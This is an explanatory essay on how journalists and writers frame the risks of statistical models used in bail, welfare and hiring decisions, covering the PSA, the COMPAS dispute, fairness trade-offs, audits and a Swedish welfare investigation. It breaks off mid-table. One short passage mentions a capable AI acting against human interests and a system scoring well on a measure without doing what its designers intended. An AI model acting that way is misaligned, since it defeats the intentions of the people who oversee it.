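# How journalists, podcasts and public intellectuals describe the risks of machine learning models that make decisions about people

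## The models, the popular accounts and what framing means

Courts, welfare offices, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help make decisions about individuals. Such a model uses records of past cases to estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date, cheat on a benefit claim or fall ill, and an official usually acts on the estimate. These decisions are consequential, meaning they change a person's liberty, income, work, housing, health care or safety. Most people know the dangers only from newspapers, popular books, podcasts and video, and those accounts disagree about what goes wrong and who should fix it.

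### From court records to a judge's decision

A judge at a bail hearing in an American county might have to decide whether a 21-year-old man accused of shoplifting can go home until trial, and on what conditions. The man has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. His case file includes a report with two scores, each on a scale of 1 to 6.

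The man is invented, but the tool is the real Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a manual for counties considering the tool, its makers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail. Someone in jail cannot skip a hearing, so his record does not show what he would have done if released. The tool is therefore based on the behaviour of people whom earlier judges had released.

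Researchers used the usable cases to pick the nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, that best predicted whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, and then gave each factor a weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, report that the weights appear to be logistic regression results rounded to whole numbers. Logistic regression is a standard technique that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. The result is a model, which is a procedure fitted to past data that turns facts about a case into a prediction or score.

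This model is simple enough to work by hand, using the points listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For his new-arrest score, the man gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed court date. The total of 7 converts to a 5 on the six-step scale. For his failure-to-appear score, he gets 4 points, which convert to a 4. The 5 and the 4 are risk scores, a model's estimates of how likely a person is to do or suffer something, used to rank or flag people.

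Scores affect people only once somebody attaches consequences to them, which counties do with a grid that matches pairs of scores to conditions of release. In the *Sample Release Matrix* of the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, a 5 for new arrest means a 55% chance of staying arrest-free, and a 4 for appearance means a 73% chance of appearing in court. These scores place the man in Level 2, with telephone check-ins and possibly other conditions. If he were 23 with the same record, he would have two fewer points, which would lower his new arrest score to 4 and place him in Level 1, with court reminders but no check-ins.

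Local officials set the thresholds between those levels, which are the scores at which treatment changes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves them to fill in every cell of the grid, and notes that officials in a county new to the tool do not yet know how often local defendants succeed at each score. The grid does not include jail because it applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant.

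The judge may also ignore the report. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The recommendation was either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decision matched it in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and in 69.9% when the judge could not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

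Popular retellings of this example can easily omit that the PSA is hardly "artificial intelligence" in the current sense, and that it predicts arrests rather than crimes. Most court tools use older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in use that relied on modern machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combined many decision trees. Arrests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for crime. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on how many officers a place has and where they patrol.

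### The errors, counted on 100 people

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants, 30 of whom a model has flagged as high risk. Police arrest 25 of the 100 before their trials.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested before trial | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not arrested | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 25%. Of the 75 people who were not arrested, the model flagged 15, so the false positive rate is 20%. Of the 25 who were arrested, the model failed to flag 10, so the false negative rate is 40%. Of the 30 people the model flagged, 15 were later arrested, so precision is 50%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a statistical study of a court risk tool, uses the same definitions but calls precision "positive predictive value". Equal precision across groups is called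 predictive parity.

The 15 people the tool flagged who were not arrested make up a fifth of everyone who was not arrested and half of everyone flagged. Readers who see only one of these figures will get a rather different impression of the tool depending on which one it is.

Accuracy alone is less useful than it sounds. The model was right about 75 of the 100 people, but a model that flagged nobody would also have been right about 75.

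Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the court lowered it so that the model flagged 50 people, they might include 20 of the 25 who would be arrested and 30 of the 75 who would not. The false negative rate would halve to 20%, the false positive rate would double to 40%, and precision would fall to 40%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a future arrest than to flag someone needlessly. Chouldechova cites estimates ranging from 2.6 to more than 15 times worse. At 2.6, the original threshold does slightly less harm in this example, and at 15 the lower one does much less. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, data cannot settle where to set the threshold, because the choice is a value judgement.

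### Framing and agenda-setting

Here are two invented headlines about the model in the table:

- "Court software flags one in five law-abiding defendants as dangerous"
- "Four in ten rearrested suspects had passed county's risk test"

The numbers in both headlines are correct, though the word "law-abiding" is less certain, since the court knows only that police did not arrest these people. The headlines differ in their framing, a concept that communication researchers mostly take from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in order to promote a particular view of the matter. A frame can include a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, but it need not include all four.

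In the "one in five" headline, the problem is suspicion of people who gave no cause for it. The software is to blame, the accused are wronged, and the natural remedy is to raise the threshold or drop the tool. In the "four in ten" headline, the problem is danger to the public. The cause is a lax test, the implied judgement is that officials were careless, and the remedy is to lower the threshold or hold more people. Each remedy makes the other headline's problem worse. Neither headline includes that, or the fact that county officials chose the threshold. Entman thought such omissions could guide an audience as strongly as what a text includes.

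The best-known evidence that framing affects people's choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under that same programme, only 22% chose it.

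The disease experiment varied the wording and kept the facts fixed, but the two headlines use different facts, which some researchers would not call framing. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object that if any change of emphasis counts as a frame, the term covers nearly all persuasion. On their stricter view, a fair test would compare "flags 20% of the people police never arrest" with "clears 80%" of them. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, reports the same complaint, that definitions like Entman's are "too loose to have practical value", but still uses Entman's. The looser definition seems more useful for news about models, because the reporter's main choice is which number to print. Under that definition, though, the disease experiment is only indirect evidence of how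 such choices affect readers.

Framing differs from agenda-setting, which is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, regardless of their opinions on those issues. If a newspaper ran a story about court software every week for a year, its readers might start to count the subject among the county's serious problems. That would be agenda-setting, and it could happen with either headline.

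McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea during the US presidential campaign of 1968. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and compared the issues these voters named with the issues that their newspapers, magazines and television news had stressed. The correlation was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", but they admitted that a correlation does not prove the effect. The study compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and it could not rule out that editors were following their readers' concerns. Researchers also disagree about how agenda-setting relates to framing. McCombs later argued that framing is just agenda-setting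 applied to the aspects of an issue, while Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it.

### Four explanations of what goes wrong

Popular accounts of risky models differ most in the cause they name. Four explanations cover most of them.

In the bias account, a model treats groups unequally, for instance by wrongly flagging Black defendants more often than white ones. In the wrong-goal account, a model's stated target differs from what people wanted, as when a court wants to prevent crime and the model predicts arrests. In the undeserved-authority account, people trust or obey a model more than its accuracy or openness warrants. In the loss-of-control account, a capable AI system may act against human interests in ways people cannot stop.

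Several of these accounts can apply to the same tool. Critics could use any of the first three against the PSA, for example. The loss-of-control account does not apply to it, because a list of nine weighted factors cannot resist correction, and writers who give that account are describing far more capable systems.

They also tend to use the word alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The same word names the research field that works on this. The task is hard partly because designers have to express their intention as something a computer can measure, and a system may then do well on the measure without doing what the designers intended.

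### Where the accounts appear

Newsroom investigations are the most likely of these accounts to contain new evidence, because reporters obtain records, run tests and interview people a model has scored. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, stress that journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, are free to publish findings that conflict with the company's goals. Popular books gather many such cases under one argument. Interview podcasts give a researcher or author an hour or more to explain a position, often with little challenge from the host. Opinion columns argue for a judgement or a remedy in under about a thousand words, and online videos range from lectures to short clips. These forms draw on one another, so an investigation may later appear in a book chapter, then in a podcast interview, then in a video clip.

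A short chronology:

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the loss-of-control account to general readers.
- Mid-2010s: AI quickly becomes a common subject in the press, and later coverage grows more critical, as Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found in four British and American outlets.
- 2016: The news organisation ProPublica publishes *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, about software that predicts reoffending. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* follows a few months later.
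- 2018: The political scientist Virginia Eubanks takes the subject into welfare offices in *Automating Inequality*.
- 2020: The writer Brian Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem*, which treats unfair models and unsafe ones in the same book.
- 2021: The Dutch government resigns over a scandal in which the tax authority, partly with the help of a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.
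- 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT in November, and AI becomes a product that readers have used themselves.
- 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing proponents of the loss-of-control account, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
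- 2026: Ten years after *Machine Bias*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

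## The bias account and the dispute over unequal errors

*Machine Bias*, which ProPublica published on 23 May 2016, did much to make the bias account famous. Angwin and colleagues examined COMPAS, a set of risk scores that Northpointe sells to courts and prisons. They reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same thing for defendants of every race. Both claims held for the same data, and several groups of researchers spent the following months working out how both could be true.

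### How ProPublica built the story

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Their questionnaire has 137 items. Some answers come from criminal records and the rest from defendants, who say, for example, how many of their friends take illegal drugs and whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None of the questions is about race. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Northpointe said that most of the items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It was replying to a 2018 article in that journal that described COMPAS as using all 137 answers to calculate the score. Outsiders cannot check Northpointe's claim because the company keeps its calculation secret.

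The scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large and uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a records request. They kept the 11,757 people with pretrial scores and searched for them by name and date of birth in about 80,000 court records. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in just under 4%.

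They then had to decide what counted as reoffending. They used a new arrest within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", since the guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants with a full two years of records, the results were these:

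| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The article's own table had only the two middle rows, though its text mentioned in half a sentence that COMPAS made mistakes about both groups "at roughly the same rate".

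Most readers will remember the two defendants better than the percentages. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and tried to ride off on them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, while Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated her high risk and him low risk. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

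The pair is a fair illustration of the claim about race, but only the error rates support that claim. The same records contained 349 white defendants who, like Borden, were labeled higher risk and had no new arrest, and 532 Black defendants who, like Prater, were labeled low risk and had a new arrest. The reporters could have chosen a pair that showed the opposite.

The article's best evidence that a score can change someone's punishment comes from another state, Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and his lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. Brennan later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

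Broward County does not use the scores in sentencing. The judge who ran most of its release hearings told the reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Defendants with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but the reporters conceded that this might reflect poverty, since people with high scores may be less able to pay bail. So the reporters had shown unequal errors in Broward and a harsher sentence elsewhere, but they had not measured how much the errors harmed Broward's Black defendants.

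### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument was predictive parity, meaning that about 60% of defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. On this view, unequal false positive rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

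Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on a related ground, calibration, and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics. A score is calibrated if each value corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in every group, so a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score 7 are equally likely to be rearrested. Predictive parity requires only that flagged defendants, taken together, have the same chance of rearrest in every group.

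Northpointe counted how many people with a given label were arrested again, while ProPublica counted how many of the people who were not arrested again had that label. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether police will arrest him again, so Northpointe's measure is the natural one for her to use. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has more reason to care about ProPublica's. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Hamilton (2019), who analysed the language of the dispute, lists the choice of error measure first among the two sides' strategies.

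The two questions are easy to confuse, and the reporters did so. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of comparable white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been labeled higher risk. Among all defendants labeled higher risk, COMPAS was wrong about 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white ones, the reverse of what ProPublica wrote. A follow-up article, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, then described white defendants with low-risk labels as far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similar scores. In the Broward data, 29% of the white defendants with low-risk labels faced new charges, compared with 35% of the Black defendants. A post by the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2017), under the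 same headline, repeated the mistake. The original table was still correct.

Northpointe also objected to the threshold, arguing that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the racial gap grew when the reporters counted only high scores, with Black defendants then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labelled higher risk. That seems a good answer, and Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher threshold.

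A third argument was about what caused the racial difference in scores. ProPublica compared defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history, with the same record of later arrests, and found Black defendants still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Northpointe called this analysis misspecified. Even if it is sound, it does not identify the cause. The company had told the reporters that the formula included education and employment, and Brennan admitted that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said.

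### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that a single equation relates the base rate, precision and the two error rates. To derive it, suppose a court scores N people, with base rate p, precision PPV, false negative rate FNR and false positive rate FPR.

1. Police arrest Np people again. The model flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives.
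3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the N(1 − p) people with no new arrest. N cancels, leaving:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never flags anyone.

A hypothetical model makes predictions about two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, the model has a precision of 75% and a false negative rate of 40%.

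| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 400 | 240 |
| False positives | 100 | 60 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

In both groups, three in four flags are correct, as Northpointe would want. Yet someone in Group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in Group B. Group A has more flags and therefore more false positives, which are spread over fewer law-abiding people. This disparity can arise even if the model doesn't use race and nobody intends the result.

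The Broward figures also fit the equation. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from Black defendants' lower false negative rate, and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for the largest part of the gap.

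Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that does not depend on a threshold. They asked for three things:

- Scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The main step in the proof is a line of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If future reoffenders average x and everyone else averages y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups, this equation can hold for both only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of those exceptions nearly holds.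 The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as a computer's.

A court can still choose which inequality to accept. It could keep precision equal and lower Group A's false positive rate to 8.6%, but the model would then have to miss 74% of the people in Group A whom police arrest again. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. She told ProPublica that she had reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The drawback is that a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score may get different labels, which she described as having to "treat people differently."

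Editors framed the mathematics in opposite ways. ProPublica called bias "mathematically inevitable" in its headline, which is true only if unequal error rates count as bias. By Northpointe's definition, COMPAS had little or no bias. In the Washington Post, Corbett-Davies (2016) and three co-authors presented the dispute as "a subtle ethical question" about what fairness means, under a headline that ended "It's actually not that clear". Wisconsin's public defenders told their colleagues that the research would support a legal challenge to COMPAS. By then, the state's Supreme Court had cited the controversy in a ruling that allowed judges to keep using the scores in sentencing.

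Neither definition of fairness corrects for differences in how often police catch offenders. Suppose that half of each group in the example commits a new crime, and that police catch every offender in Group A but only three in five in Group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, as in the table. The difference would come entirely from policing, and 200 of the 700 people in Group B's "not arrested" row would be offenders whom police had not caught. Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness may mislead for this reason. She cites FBI figures in which police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. The incompatibility result shows that Northpointe's defence is consistent with its data, but it cannot show that the data are equally accurate for both groups.

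### Narayanan's objection to the whole argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks researchers have spent too long on this puzzle. He is a co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which he calls a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", and of *AI Snake Oil*, a popular book about AI that does not work as promised. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026), an essay dated August 2025, he argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the officials, the rules and the chance to appeal, and that looking for it in the model's statistics alone is a category error.

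His best example is Kentucky, where a risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones. The researcher Megan Stevenson traced the difference to judges' behavior, which no comparison of the tool's error rates would have revealed. After the tool arrived, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

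Narayanan suggests that the bias account succeeded, even though the statistics measure so little of what happens to people, because it was useful to each profession. Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem that left out the courts and welfare offices. Legal scholars got new puzzles under an established body of discrimination law. Journalists got a wrong that readers recognise at once, whereas a missing right of appeal is just as serious but stirs fewer people. He observes that the long academic debate over whether unequal error rates even matter "mattered little in terms of public perception". Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality could draw new attention to old injustices, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central model than in thousands of scattered human decisions.

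Companies had their own reasons to prefer the bias account. A vendor can reduce a disparity by adjusting its model, which threatens it much less than a demand to reform hiring or bail. Narayanan argues that firms therefore adopted the criticism in a diluted form, under names such as "responsible AI". He admits to using a "broad brush", and he interprets the firms' motives more than he tests them. But his interpretation explains how civil rights lawyers and software vendors came to use the same terms.

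To show what that vocabulary hides, Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity and asks whether it would then be just to jail people because of a COMPAS score. He uses the term "precrime" for locking someone up for what he might do, and detention before trial based on a prediction is a form of it. Some philosophers and lawyers object that this fails to treat the person as responsible for his own choices. Narayanan does not take a side, but he wants the question asked. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to answer it by having survey respondents choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who were that dangerous, and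 equal error rates would not remove this objection.

A simpler question about hiring tools is whether they work. Some score personality from recorded video interviews, and others from games, such as one that times how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. As far as Narayanan knows, the vendors have allowed independent audits for bias but never for validity, meaning whether a score predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random could treat every racial group equally, but he argues that it would still demean people by making them perform for a machine. Employers use these tests mostly for retail and call-centre jobs, and seldom for jobs like those of the psychologists and engineers who build them. Fairness measures don't capture this pattern because they compare applicants within a single system.

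Other cases raise questions of procedure or politics. Narayanan blames much of the Dutch benefits scandal on the lack of any real chance to appeal. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods Amazon chose for free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks no definition of fairness will settle how far a retailer should make up for a history of segregation, and that the question is one for democratic politics.

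### The case for measuring disparities anyway

Narayanan concedes quite a lot to the other side. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening CVs after its staff found it was biased against women. British police changed a tool that helped them make custody decisions because of worries that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, though Narayanan refers readers to a later outside evaluation of that change. He writes that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. He also accepts unequal error rates as "diagnostics", signs that a decision system may be discriminating, but never as targets for a model to hit. And he is unsure whether the push for fairness does harm by delaying deeper reforms, because that is hard to test.

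His list of corrections does not include the most famous case, COMPAS. Months after *Machine Bias* came out, officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the tool.

Even so, disparities seem worth measuring, because they can turn into unequal punishment. Chouldechova calculated that if a court adds a fixed penalty for everyone who is flagged, the average difference in punishment between two groups of people who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. At the Broward error rates, a penalty of one extra year would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend served about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. She also applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward records and found that Black defendants received longer hypothetical sentences for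 every level of charge except the gravest, where there were too few cases to tell. The conclusion reverses if a flag brings help, such as drug treatment, instead of punishment.

It also matters how well people make these decisions without a model. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals, and other studies that look for racial bias in the decisions of parole boards and judges. She advises making sure that such tools are free of biases that would harm a group, rather than abandoning them "on the basis of negative headlines". Checking for those biases, or comparing a model with the officials it replaces, requires counting errors by group.

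People interested in disparities can also ask Narayanan's questions. *Machine Bias* reported that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as future violent offenders went on to commit a violent crime, that defendants could rarely challenge their scores, and that few independent researchers had tested such tools. The 20% figure came from the same records as the racial comparison. Reporters who later investigated a Swedish welfare model also compared its errors between groups, and Brian Christian gave the COMPAS dispute a prominent place in *The Alignment Problem*. The comparison by race drew the attention, but anyone with both scores and outcomes can check whether a model works and whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups.

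### Bias audits by 2026

Audits of hiring tools usually lack data on outcomes. A bias audit is a check, often by an outside firm, on whether a tool's results differ between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires one, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law took effect in January 2023, and Mobley and Flanagan's *New York City set to enforce AI law* (2023) gave 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

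The city's auditors compare how often a tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex, race and ethnicity. They do not need to know how anyone later performed in the job, so their audits do not measure error rates, as ProPublica did, or precision, as Northpointe did. The audits also do not show whether the tool can pick good workers.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,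 add that the department took complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a more combative commissioner, more staff and more money, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect tougher treatment. That warning concerned the department's work in general, so it is unclear how much of the new attention hiring tools will get.

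Better enforcement would not fix the weakness in the test itself. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. This could happen, for example, if an audit averages results across jobs. Suppose a tool picks 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Overall it picks 100 of 200 from each group, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would find nothing wrong.

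Lawsuits and state laws now put more pressure on vendors and employers than audits do. The largest test is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants accuse the software company Workday of age discrimination, which New York's audits do not cover. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that in November the company asked the court to split the 15,000-person action into individual suits. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which removes one of the things that Narayanan thinks attracted them to automated hiring.

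The federal government, by contrast, has moved against disparate impact, the doctrine that many complaints about hiring models rely on. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group, even if nobody intended that. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the government argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the doctrine contradicts Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work. Narayanan recalls in his essay that his co-author Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many efforts to make algorithms fair would meet resistance once opponents saw them as affirmative action in disguise.

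## How reporters test a model they cannot inspect

ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because it obtained both the scores and the later arrest records under Florida's public records laws. Reporters seldom get both. Much of what the public knows about models in European welfare offices comes from journalists who had part of the evidence and had to work out what they could prove with it. Journalists call this work algorithmic accountability reporting.

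*How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the method in unusual detail. Lighthouse Reports and the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet investigated a model that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses to score parents who claim a benefit for days spent at home with a sick child. The model is meant to find applications likely to contain mistakes. The agency sends the highest-scoring parents to investigators who suspect them of making those mistakes on purpose.

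### Getting hold of the data

Reporters first have to find out that a model exists. *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network compiled from a 2023 conference panel, suggests ways to do this and to learn how the model works. Private vendors do not have to answer public-records requests, so the reporter Hilke Schellmann looks for public bodies that buy from them and for trademark filings that describe new products. Garance Burke of the Associated Press asks for officials' emails and, if she cannot get the training data, for the model's variables and their weights. None of this requires much computing skill, and Schellmann said she "wouldn't know what to do with an actual algorithm".

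In Sweden, Lighthouse sent its first request in October 2021, and the agency kept refusing for three years. It would not say how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained them on random samples, saying that fraudsters might use the answers. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too. One senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" in an email, forgetting that a reporter was copied in.

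The agency had withheld the dataset, but the reporters obtained it from the ISF, the independent body that supervises the agency. The ISF had concluded in a 2018 report that the model did not treat people equally, and it gave the reporters the data behind that report when they requested it.

The file covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random. The file came in five versions, each with a different characteristic: sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. Swedish statisticians count people as having a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. The reporters never got the model's code or a list of the facts it uses.

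### Why the random cases matter

Investigators checked all of the model's 5,082 cases, which is enough to calculate its precision. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these cases because it also depends on how many parents made no mistake, and nobody had investigated most of those parents. The cases also don't show which groups make more mistakes. If a model sends investigators mostly to women, most of the mistakes they find will be women's, even if men make just as many.

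The 1,047 random cases solve both problems, because they resemble the whole population of 977,730 applicants. Lighthouse used them roughly as follows, here for men:

1. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so about 429,600 of all applicants were men.
2. Multiplying that number by the share of men in the random sample who had made no mistake gives the number of men without a mistake.
3. Dividing the number of men whom the model wrongly flagged by the result of step 2 gives the false positive rate for men.

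The random sample is rather small, with about 460 men and 587 women. If a fifth of each sex made mistakes, chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points, so the sample could easily miss a modest difference. The false positive rates are less sensitive to this uncertainty. Raising a group's share of mistakes from 20% to 25% changes the number of people without a mistake by only about 6%, far too little to explain the gaps the reporters found. The reporters also resampled the data 10,000 times to check that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

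### What the Swedish data showed

Where ProPublica had built its story on one pair of error rates, Lighthouse tested the Swedish data against six definitions of fairness. Three of them produced these results:

| Groups compared | Ratio of flagging rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
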